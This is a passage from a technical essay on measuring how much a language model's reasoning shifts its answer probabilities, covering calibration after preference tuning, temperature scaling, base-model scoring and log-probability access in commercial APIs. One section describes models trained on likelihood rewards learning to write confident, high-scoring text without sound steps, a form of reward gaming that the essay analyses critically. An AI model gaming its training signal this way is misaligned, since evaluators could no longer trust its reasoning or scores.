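|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.04 |
| 0.1 in both conditions | 0.54 | 0.96 | 3.04 |
| 0.1 without reasoning, 0.3 with it | 0.54 | 0.99 | 5.04 |

If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is the same after any reasoning, and the shift cancels. But a preference reward depends on the whole reply. A reply that argues for San José and then answers "Alajuela" contradicts itself, and raters will probably dislike it more than "Alajuela" alone. The gap is then larger with reasoning, which raises the score even though the reasoning is no better.

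Training may not reach this optimum. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 on mathematics problems. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the formula implies that the answer's log odds would rise by 1,000 nats, but training stops long before that.

Training may also miss the optimal distribution, which keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among replies that earn the full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this can happen when many replies earn that reward, β is small and the model cannot represent the optimal distribution exactly. In the training objective, a higher share of valid replies then outweighs any loss of variety, and a model that always gives the same valid reply has nearly the highest share possible. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level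 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull towards a single outcome to the reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. A researcher therefore cannot calculate the shift in probabilities from the reward and β and subtract it.

### Uniform sharpening

Training can also multiply the log odds by a factor greater than 1 instead of adding a constant to them. This moves probabilities above one half towards 1 and those below one half towards 0.

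| Change to the log odds | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference | Log ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| Doubled in both conditions | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.85 | 6.09 |
| Doubled only with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 5.24 |

Doubling both log odds doubles the weight of evidence, so an apparent factor of 21 becomes 441. If the log odds are multiplied by the same amount for every question, the weights keep their order and only their size is wrong.

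Sharpening that occurs only with reasoning does more damage because it gives a nonzero score even to reasoning that has no effect. An answer with a probability of 0.73 would rise to 0.88, a gain of 1 nat in log-odds, while one with a probability of 0.30 would fall to 0.16, a loss of 0.85 nats. Any text would then seem to support the answer that was already ahead.

Comparing the tuned model with the base model can help tell the two changes apart. In a plot of the tuned model's log odds against the base model's for many questions, a constant shift moves the line up or down, while sharpening makes it steeper.

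### Calibration before and after tuning

The broadest evidence comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 replies and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence and checked how often that group's answer was right. This share estimates the direct-answer probability of a whole answer class when the model answers directly, and the marginal answer probability when it reasons first.

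Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the first result to the pretraining loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. With two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement. A reward for correct answers instead favors higher confidence, since the average reward rises from 0.52 at 60% confidence to 0.54 at 70% and 0.60 at 100%.

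They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to the absence of improvements of this kind. Theory only partly supports the claim that pretraining finds these improvements, and the claim also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict this distribution from the question alone. Where the add-ons predicted it well, the models tended to be better calibrated.

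The same condition explains why reasoning can worsen calibration even without reward training. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the steps. Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 replies than that accuracy would justify. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on competition-style ones, so no single correction for overconfidence can fit both.

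Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of the training stages: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, and a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

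In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for supervised fine-tuning. Every kind of further training they examined worsened calibration on trivia questions in the Olmo 2 models, whose developers released a version from each training stage. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in one reply, which also depends on wording, so the two findings do not directly conflict. Even a well-fitted model matches only the replies in its training examples, which are a selected sample.

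Training on correctness alone can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training raised Qwen3-8B's confidence on competition mathematics even when its answers were wrong, and that its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, link the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, for example, a tuned model often gives the preferred reply much more than 70% of their combined probability. Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

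The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen even if training works perfectly. Reward models commonly set the reward gap between two replies equal to the log odds that a person prefers one to the other, so a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 0.1, tuning shifts the model's log odds by 8.5 nats toward the preferred reply. If the reference model gave the two equal probability, the tuned model gives the preferred one 99.98% of their combined probability.

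Raters' preferences may be unrelated to truth, which can distort a confirmation score. If raters slightly favour confident or familiar answers, the tuned model can give those answers probabilities close to one before it has processed any reasoning. The difference and the log ratio can then barely rise.

### Models trained on the score itself

Some training methods use a reward that is very close to a confirmation score. In *RLPR*, the model writes its reasoning for a question with a known reference answer. The reward is the average probability of the reference answer's tokens after the reasoning, minus the same average without the reasoning, limited to between 0 and 1. This is essentially the difference measure, with the average without the reasoning as the prior.

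The reward averages probabilities over tokens, so it can differ from the change in the probability of the whole answer. If "San" and "José" have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.75 without reasoning, and 0.92 and 0.98 with it, the reward is 0.95 − 0.575 = 0.375, although the probability of the whole name rises by 0.60. Because the reward cannot fall below zero, reasoning that lowers the probability of the correct answer gets the same reward as reasoning that has no effect.

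A related method, VeriFree, uses the probability of the whole reference answer after the reasoning, with nothing subtracted. This probability equals the average reward from sampling the final answer many times and scoring each exact match 1 and anything else 0.

Both rewards work as training signals. With the same 7-billion-parameter base model, *RLPR* averaged 53.6% on seven sets of reasoning problems, compared with 52.6% for a reward from rule-based answer checking and 49.4% for VeriFree.

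Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared such rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows their results for the Llama model on competition mathematics. Perplexity is low if the model gives the tokens of the correct answer high probabilities, and it rises steeply if the model gives high probability to a wrong answer instead.

| Reward | Correct, most likely tokens | Correct, sampled | Perplexity |
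|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer is right | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

The first column hardly varies, but the probabilities behind it differ greatly. Lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces a probability reward by 0.009 and a log-probability reward by 2.30. The log-probability reward therefore leads the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer, which also explains why the model does worse when its answers are sampled. A model trained this way seems better for calculating log odds. Perplexity is only indirect evidence of this, though, since a model can have low perplexity and still be miscalibrated.

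Log-probability rewards, which measure how much a model's reasoning helps, can nearly eliminate that reasoning. When the Llama model was trained on long mathematical proofs, its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the model predicted the proofs no better than one trained to answer without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, longer reasoning was associated with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, which may have started the decline.

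Once a model has been trained on the score, a high score is weaker evidence that its reasoning is sound. Suppose that before training, sound reasoning gets a high score 80% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time. A high score then multiplies the odds that the reasoning is sound by four. If training raises these figures to 98% and 90%, the factor falls to 1.09. The model has learned to write text that scores high, and a firmly stated answer scores high even without any sound steps.

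The reference answer offers some protection, because reasoning that asserts a wrong answer gets little reward during training. But a lucky guess followed by a confident conclusion gets as much reward as a proof. On new questions, the model still tends to reason firmly toward some answer, with no reference answer to check it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes the general point that training signals become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. The same concern applies to the stepwise gains that Li and colleagues used as a reward. To judge the reasoning of such a model, a researcher needs a test that was not part of its training, such as checking the steps themselves.

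### Temperature scaling and recalibration

The simplest remedy for sharpening is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a number T. The researcher chooses T so that confidence matches accuracy on questions with known answers. In the sharpening example, T = 2 turns 0.16 and 0.99 back into 0.30 and 0.90, and the weight of evidence returns to 3.04.

But the same step would create an error if training added a constant. In the second row of the reward table, the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.96 and the weight is already correct, so setting T = 2 would wrongly halve it to 1.52. Calibration figures alone do not show which case applies, because either change can make a model overconfident.

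One temperature may not fit both conditions either, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning can change the direction of the error. Fitting a separate temperature for each condition can improve the calibration of both, but the average posterior may then no longer equal the prior, as it should. For answers with several tokens, the researcher should apply the temperature to the probabilities of the answer classes. Applying it at every token gives a different result, because it also changes the relative probabilities of the wordings within each class.

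The effect of temperature scaling varies by task. In Tan and colleagues' tests with labelled questions, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia from 0.173 to 0.023, but reduced the ECE of Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions only from 0.257 to 0.226. *SupportCal* (2026) fits the temperature without labels, using the model's base version as the reference, so it relies on that version being well calibrated.

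Xiao and colleagues retrain the tuned model with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining to teach it the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the calibration error of the model's top answer, in per cent, on new questions from the same three datasets and on a separate science test.

| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | Science test: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
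|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

On the same datasets, fine-tuning reduced the error from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51% and beat temperature scaling for all four models. On the science test, it did clearly better than temperature scaling for two models and slightly worse for the other two. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose badly calibrated models, leaving out the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent, so the size of the improvement is not typical.

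A confirmation score also requires good probabilities for answers other than the most probable one. On a measure covering all four options, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning for every model on the familiar datasets, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four models on the science test.

The experiment uses only the probabilities of single answer letters, rescaled to sum to one, with no reasoning before the answer. It therefore supports correcting direct-answer probabilities only on multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

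A well-calibrated model can still be useless for measuring confirmation. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it approached random guessing, with a calibration error near zero and an accuracy of 25%. A model that always gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated if the correct letters are evenly distributed, but every confirmation score would be zero because no reasoning could change its answer probabilities.

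### Rewards for calibration over meanings

A correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, so a model is not penalized for repeating the same wrong answer with full confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward based on agreement among eight sampled replies to a question. A correct reply earns the share of the other replies that agree with it, and an incorrect reply earns the share that disagree.

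Suppose five of the replies are "San José", two are "Alajuela" and one is "Cartago". Each correct reply agrees with four of the other seven and earns 0.57. Each "Alajuela" disagrees with six of the other seven and earns 0.86, while "Cartago" disagrees with all seven and earns 1. This reward can therefore favour wrong answers over right ones. When Yu and colleagues used it alone, accuracy fell to about 3%, so they combine it with the correctness reward.

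The combination reduced the average ECE on four sets of short factual questions from 0.173 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral. Correctness training alone left the average ECE almost unchanged, at 0.186, 0.258 and 0.206 respectively. The benefit also appeared with four other ways of measuring confidence from the same replies, so it does not depend on one confidence formula.

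This makes agreement between sampled answers a better guide to whether the model is right, but it does not calibrate the answer probability after a particular piece of reasoning. The reward is also designed to spread out wrong answers, so the log odds between two wrong answers partly reflect the training objective. A researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning favours Alajuela over Cartago would do better with a model without this training.

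In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) leave the model unchanged. They sample two replies to each of many questions and record whether the answers match, to learn how often an independent reply agrees with one that has a given token probability. This lets them convert the token probability into an estimate of the marginal answer probability without needing to know the correct answers. But the estimate is an average over all questions with the same token probability, so it may be far off for a single question. It also no longer describes one piece of reasoning, so it loses the distinction that a confirmation score depends on.

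### Scoring with the base model

If base models are better calibrated, one can let the tuned model write the reply and use the base model to measure the reply's probability. Tan and colleagues feed the reply to the base version and average the probabilities of its tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the ECE on trivia from 0.173 to 0.031, nearly as low as with temperature scaling that uses labels. On another set of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.453 only to 0.246. Across five datasets and three model families, the error was on average 42.9% lower than with the best competing methods that use no labels.

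Zollo and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence from base models was poorly calibrated for reasoning models. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues studied factual questions, whereas a reasoning model writes long texts unlike most of what its base model learned from. Nakkiran and colleagues' results also suggest caution, since they found that base models were well calibrated only when the models answered directly.

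Both probabilities in a confirmation score have to come from the base model. In the sharpening example, the base model gives a prior of 0.30 and a posterior of 0.90, while the tuned model gives 0.16 and 0.99. Combining the base model's prior with the tuned model's posterior gives a weight of 5.24 nats, which is not the weight for either model.

If both probabilities come from the base model, the score has a clear meaning, but it measures how the text affects a different model from the one that wrote it. The score can help show whether the reasoning makes the answer more predictable to a model without preference fine-tuning, but not how much the reasoning changed the answer of the model that wrote it. A step that strongly affects the base model's probabilities may have had no effect on the other model's answer. Researchers also still have to control for conclusions stated in the reasoning.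 Many commercial models can't be studied this way because their developers have never released the base versions.

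## Which corrections restore an evidential reading

A distortion does not affect a confirmation score if it cancels when a researcher compares the answer with and without the reasoning. Whether it cancels depends on the measure. A format preference adds a constant to an answer's log odds. Scoring only one of several wordings multiplies the answer's probability by that wording's share. Uniform sharpening multiplies the log odds by a factor.

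### What cancels in which measure

The table assumes that each distortion is the same with and without the reasoning.

| Measure | Offset b added to the log odds | Share s of the answer class | Log odds multiplied by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Changes | Multiplied by s | Changes |
| Log ratio | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Weight of evidence | Unchanged | Changes | Multiplied by k |
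| Change in pairwise log odds | Unchanged | Unchanged | Multiplied by k |

The proofs are short. Write P₀ and P₁ for the answer's probability before and after the reasoning, and L₀ and L₁ for its log odds. An offset cancels in any difference of log odds:

(L₁ + b) − (L₀ + b) = L₁ − L₀

A share cancels in any difference of log-probabilities:

ln (sP₁) − ln (sP₀) = ln P₁ − ln P₀

In the pairwise log odds, each answer's share cancels separately, even if the two shares differ. The share does not cancel in the weight of evidence, because that measure also uses the probability of everything else, 1 − sP. As s gets smaller, this term approaches 1 in both conditions and the weight shrinks towards the log ratio. For the rise from 0.30 to 0.90, a share of 0.1 reduces the weight to 1.16 nats, close to the log ratio of 1.10.

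Scaling by a positive k turns L₁ − L₀ into k(L₁ − L₀), which keeps the same sign and preserves the ranking of scores that share the same k. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure depends only on the likelihood ratio, so an offset leaves it unchanged and scaling by a shared k preserves its ranking.

The last two entries for the weight of evidence are not generally exact when there are more than two answers, because temperature scaling multiplies the log odds between each pair of answers, not the log odds of one answer against all the others combined. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 to 0.90, 0.10 and 0, doubling the pairwise log odds raises the weight for the first answer from 3.04 to 5.40 nats instead of 6.09. Only the change in pairwise log odds follows the table exactly for any number of answers.

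This measure also comes closest to a likelihood, since for a coherent reasoner it equals the log-likelihood ratio of the two answers. However, it compares only two named answers, so it can show that reasoning favours San José over Alajuela without showing that Cartago gained more than either.

### When the distortion differs between the conditions

Nothing in the table helps if the distortion changes when the reasoning enters the prompt. Let k₀ and b₀ be the scaling and offset without the reasoning, and k₁ and b₁ those with it, where the offsets include any effect of the shares. The measured change in the pairwise log odds is then

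k₁L₁ − k₀L₀ + (b₁ − b₀)

and reasoning with no effect at all scores (k₁ − k₀)L₀ + (b₁ − b₀), which is usually not zero.

Adding text that should not change the probabilities is one way to look for such a mismatch. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) did this with dice in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. When the prompt described a single roll of a fair die, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters gave the six faces nearly equal next-token probabilities. When the prompt also mentioned the result of an earlier, independent roll, the model gave that number a higher or lower probability on the next roll. The other nine models behaved similarly. An earlier roll has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the whole change was an error. The change also depended on which number the prompt mentioned, so a constant offset could not explain it.

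A more informative test uses mirrored texts. The researcher writes two versions of the same evidence, one supporting answer A over answer B by w nats and the other supporting B over A by the same amount. The measured changes in the log odds of A against B are

k₁(L₀ + w) − k₀L₀ + (b₁ − b₀) and k₁(L₀ − w) − k₀L₀ + (b₁ − b₀)

Their average is (k₁ − k₀)L₀ + (b₁ − b₀), which is zero on every question if the distortions match. Half their difference is k₁w.

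Suppose the evidence is a statement from a source that is right four times in five, so that w is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The measured changes are +2.1 and −0.7. Half the gap between them is 1.4, which is close to w, but their average is 0.7, so adding a text to the prompt seems to shift the log odds by 0.7 nats towards A. Repeating the test on questions with different starting log odds shows whether this shift is an offset or a change in scaling. An offset, which the researcher can subtract, gives the same average every time, whereas a change in scaling gives an average that varies with the starting log odds.

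A shift towards whichever answer the text mentions has opposite signs in the two versions, so it cancels out in the average. It instead makes the gap between the versions too wide for the source's stated reliability. A model that simply repeats the source's answer would produce very large changes in both directions and still pass the test on the average, so the comparison with a bare assertion is still necessary.

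### Calibrating phrases against a known posterior

Cancellation removes some errors, but it does not establish that the remaining number is the right size. Dixon instead estimates the distortion from cases in which the correct probabilities are known. The method, called a semantic map, has four parts:

- a fixed list of states and a rule that assigns each phrase to one of them
- a separate category for phrases that match none of the states
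- a calibration step, which converts the states' probabilities in the model's replies into a posterior
- tests on new cases, including reworded prompts

In Dixon's clinical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" together have a probability of 0.60 under either of two equivalent prompts. In a fuller version, the model also gives "routine follow-up" 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10 and other phrases 0.05. Excluding the unmatched 0.05 and rescaling the rest gives 0.63 for urgent, 0.26 for routine and 0.11 for insufficient information.

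These are still the probabilities of replies. Calibration might convert them to 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, turning a clear preference in the model's replies into a near tie between the first two states. The correct posteriors used to fit this conversion must come from a source independent of the language model, because otherwise the model's output would be checked against itself.

Dixon fits a linear relation between the log ratios of the reply probabilities and the log ratios of the correct posterior probabilities. With two states, the slope and intercept of this relation are the k and b of the table. Inverting the relation removes both and returns a probability, so a researcher can use any of the measures, including the difference measure.

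The inversion works only if different posteriors lead to different reply probabilities. If two posteriors one unit apart in their log ratios always produce reply probabilities at least 0.5 apart, a measurement error of up to 0.05 in those probabilities can become an error of up to 2 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.20 in the recovered log ratios. A model that always gives the most probable answer fails this condition, and no calibration can fix this.

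The main experiment used 520 artificial problems with three states and exactly known posteriors. It was run on GPT-4.1-mini and on a smaller, older model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. For each model, Dixon fitted the relation on 240 problems and tested it on 100 others. The average Jensen–Shannon error, which is zero when two distributions match, was 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.037 for GPT-4.0-mini. Uncertainty regions designed to contain the correct posterior 90% of the time did so in 94% and 90% of the test cases, respectively.

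Before Dixon calibrated the reply probabilities, their entropy had practically no correlation with the entropy of the correct posterior (−0.001). Afterwards the correlation was 0.74. The spread of probability across phrases therefore indicated how uncertain the situation was only after calibration.

The results are less encouraging for measures that use log odds. The squared error in the log ratios was 3.86 for the first model and 3.28 for the second. With three states, this means a typical error of 1.8 to 2.0 nats in the log odds between two of them, enough to turn a factor of 21 into 3 or 150. Much of this error may come from very improbable states, because small errors in their probabilities are large on a log scale. Less than 2% of the squared error came from variation between repeated measurements, so more repetitions would hardly have helped. After this kind of calibration, the difference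 measure is safer than the weight of evidence unless a researcher has checked the log odds separately.

Rewording the prompt had little effect. Across 24 problems, the estimate stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for the other model. Order mattered more: when the evidence came before the definitions of the states, the estimate stayed within the margin in only 71% and 81% of cases. The estimates did respond to real changes, since contradictory evidence moved them in the right direction at least 96% of the time. But sensitivity to order is a serious concern for a method that compares prompts with and without reasoning, because reasoning changes the text between the question and the answer.

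The test conditions were also favourable, because the models could reply only with one of three codes, which together received almost all of the probability. Repeating a measurement cannot show that a phrase is in the wrong state either, because the error is the same each time.

### Whether a model's own reasoning has a reference posterior

Dixon's artificial problems have correct posteriors because a known random process generates the evidence. A model's own reasoning has no such source, and an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it, so the correct weight of evidence from that reasoning would be zero.

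Groups of questions with known answers provide a reference. A researcher can collect many answers to which the model gave a probability near 0.90 after reasoning and count how many were right. Suppose that answers with a direct-answer probability of about 0.30 are right 40% of the time, and those with a probability of about 0.90 after reasoning are right 70% of the time. The calibrated rise from 0.40 to 0.70 gives a weight of 1.25 nats, instead of the 3.04 nats given by the raw probabilities.

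That figure is an average over the group, so it depends on which questions the researcher included. Two pieces of reasoning with the same answer probability get the same score even if only one is valid. Training or a new subject can also change the relation, which would then need recalibrating.

One can check statements about the model's behaviour against the model itself, by sampling replies and counting. Claims about the model's inner degree of belief have no comparable reference, and Dixon does not offer the semantic map as a way to measure such beliefs.

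### Asking the model to state a probability

Wagner and Abend would avoid most of these repairs by asking the model for the probability of the event. A reward for correct predictions pushes token probabilities to extremes, but scoring a reported probability by its squared error does not. If an event has a 60% chance and the model reports q, the average error is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Reporting the probability one believes is then the most accurate response. A stated probability also refers to the event directly, so the researcher doesn't have to add up wordings.

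They concede that the probabilities current models state are often poorly calibrated, but cite evidence that these are better than estimates from token probabilities. They think further training can correct the calibration of stated probabilities, whereas correcting token probabilities would require changing the training data or the loss. They also suggest having the language model use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model, such as a Bayesian network, and calculate the probability from that.

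Dixon's other experiment supports the opposite conclusion. It used short market commentary compiled from Federal Reserve data, with a hand-checked label, such as "risk-on" or "unsure", for each of 200 test records. Probabilities calculated from phrases selected the right label for 88.5% of the records, compared with 81.5% for probabilities the same model printed as numbers, a gap with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 12.6 percentage points. The phrase probabilities also did better on two scores that penalize misplaced confidence. This shows that token probabilities can contain information missing from a printed number. However, the comparison covers only one task, and the labels record a judgement about what the commentary supports rather than what later happened in the market.

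Printed numbers are also coarse. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, note that they tend to cluster at a few common values, such as 10% or 75%. A reasoning step that raises a model's probability from 0.72 to 0.78 may leave the printed number at 75%, while a move from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 nats to the log odds at once. Their remedy is to train a model whose vocabulary has special tokens for ranges of probability, and to average the ranges:

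estimate = Σⱼ (value of range j) × P(token for range j)

If the token for 0.7 has a probability of 0.6 and the token for 0.8 has a probability of 0.4, the estimate is their weighted average, 0.74. The method uses token probabilities, but the model is trained to use these tokens to represent the probabilities of claims. It outperformed prompting and earlier trained estimators. Much of the training data consists of estimates by other language models, so errors that those models share can carry over.

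Mondal and colleagues show that a model's explicit answer can differ widely from its next-token probabilities. They gave Llama 3.3 figures for the prevalence of three conditions in hospital workers inside and outside surgical wards. The figures imply that a worker named Sam has a probability of about 15% for burnout and 11% for anxiety. When asked for the probability of anxiety in a multiple-choice question, the model assigned 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. When completing a sentence about what Sam was most likely to suffer from, it assigned 99.08% to anxiety.

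Wagner and Abend's argument explains why nearly all the probability goes to one answer, since the sentence calls for the most likely condition, but not why the model chose the wrong one. The two questions also differ, because calculating the figure for anxiety does not require comparing it with burnout. But the same pattern was common across ten open-weight models, which usually answered multiple-choice questions about dice, coins and diagnoses correctly but often favoured an unlikely outcome when continuing the text.

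So neither kind of probability can replace the other without a test. Stated probabilities are the better starting point for claims about how likely something is, especially with current models that reason before answering, which Potash found to be nearly coherent. For claims about what the model will write, token probabilities are the natural choice. If questions with known answers are available, a researcher can calibrate both kinds on some of them and compare their errors on the rest.

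A stated probability does not solve the problem of the prior either, because the researcher still has to sample many pieces of reasoning, have the model output a probability after each, and use the average as the prior.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has to name the capital of Costa Rica, and the candidates are San José, Cartago and Alajuela. A researcher wants to know how strongly the following reasoning favours San José over Cartago, the most plausible wrong answer: "Cartago was the colonial capital. Soon after independence the government moved to what is now the country's largest city, so the capital is San José."

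Before measuring anything, the researcher fixes this pair, five prompt formats, and the wordings that count as each answer. The researcher cuts off the model's reasoning before it first states its conclusion, and introduces the answer with the same phrase, "The capital is", in every condition.

To estimate the prior, the researcher samples 100 pieces of reasoning in each format, cuts them off in the same way as the text being scored, and averages the answer probabilities. The prior and the posterior therefore come from the same procedure. The estimate takes 500 model runs.

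The next correction adds the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In the first format, "San José" has a prior probability of 0.28 and "San Jose", without the accent, has 0.12, for a total of 0.40. After the reasoning, they have 0.76 and 0.04, for a total of 0.80, while Cartago falls from 0.40 to 0.10. With the accented spelling alone, the log odds of San José over Cartago rise by 2.39 nats. With both spellings, they rise by 2.08, so 0.31 nats of the first figure came from a shift between spellings.

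The control is "This is a standard geography question, so the capital is San José", again without its conclusion. Each pair of probabilities in the table is for San José and Cartago, and the last two columns give the change in the log odds between the two cities.

| Format | Prior | After the control | After the reasoning | Reasoning against prior | Reasoning against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
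| 1 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.36 | 0.80, 0.10 | 2.08 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.54, 0.27 | 0.84, 0.07 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.45 | 0.72, 0.12 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.48, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.10 | 2.71 | 2.53 |

The prior odds range from 1.67 in favour of San José in the second format to 2 in favour of Cartago in the fifth. The changes vary less, because a preference due to the format cancels within each row.

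The average change from the prior is 2.15 nats, with a 95% interval from 1.68 to 2.62. Against the control it is 1.96 nats, with an interval from 1.53 to 2.39. The content of the reasoning thus multiplies the odds of San José against Cartago by about 7 compared with an empty remark (interval roughly 4.6 to 11). Both intervals in nats come from the spread over the five formats (the standard deviation divided by √5, multiplied by 2.78). They assume that the formats are a fair sample of those the researcher cares about, so the median and range are worth reporting too. For the comparison with the control, the median is 1.86 nats and the range is 1.61 to 2.53.

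In the third format, San José, Cartago and Alajuela have probabilities of 0.72, 0.12 and 0.10 after the reasoning. The remaining 0.06 belongs to strings that match none of the listed wordings. If all of these were wordings of Cartago, the log odds of San José against Cartago would fall by 0.41 nats, as much as the half-width of the interval. The researcher should therefore read the most probable unmatched strings and assign them to cities where possible.

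The other check is to run the mirrored test with the same formats on other questions. If the average shift is 0.1 nats, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.4 and no trend with the starting log odds, there is no clear reason to subtract anything. A shift of up to 0.4 nats could still have gone undetected, and researchers should report that possibility with the result.

The score of 1.96 nats measures how much the argument changes what this model will answer. Using it as evidence about the truth requires calibrating it on questions with known answers. Suppose that, on those questions, the log odds that the favoured answer is right rise by only half a nat for every nat of measured change. The corrected score is then 0.98 nats, and the factor by which the argument multiplies the odds falls from about 7 to 2.7.

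### Access to log-probabilities

To use this procedure, a researcher must be able to read the model's reasoning, shorten or replace it, and insert the edited version where the original would go. The researcher must also be able to obtain the probability of any chosen answer, including one too improbable to appear in a list of probable tokens, and the model must stay the same throughout. Open-weight models that researchers run themselves meet these requirements, so Mondal and colleagues studied only such models.

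Commercial services offer much less, and recent models often offer less than older ones.

| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models run locally | All tokens, with or without reasoning |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| Gemini 3 series | Not available |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Not available |

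The entries for the GPT-6 family follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none", a setting that Astra and 6.1 Sol do not have. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* already limited log-probabilities in the same way. It also suggests asking the model to outline its steps when reasoning is off. A researcher can score this outline because it is part of the visible reply, but it may differ from the reasoning the model would write with reasoning on.

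Documented support for log-probabilities does not always work in practice. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that with reasoning switched off, they could get the log-probability of the chosen token from several GPT-5 models, but requests for two or more alternatives failed on some of them. Calculating pairwise log odds requires the log-probability of at least one alternative.

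Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's Vertex AI service would provide log-probabilities for the chosen token and its main alternatives. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that this is the intended behaviour for the 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped working on 2.5 too.

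Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. The interface ignores both settings for requesting log-probabilities and gives no error message, so a program may run normally but return nothing to score.

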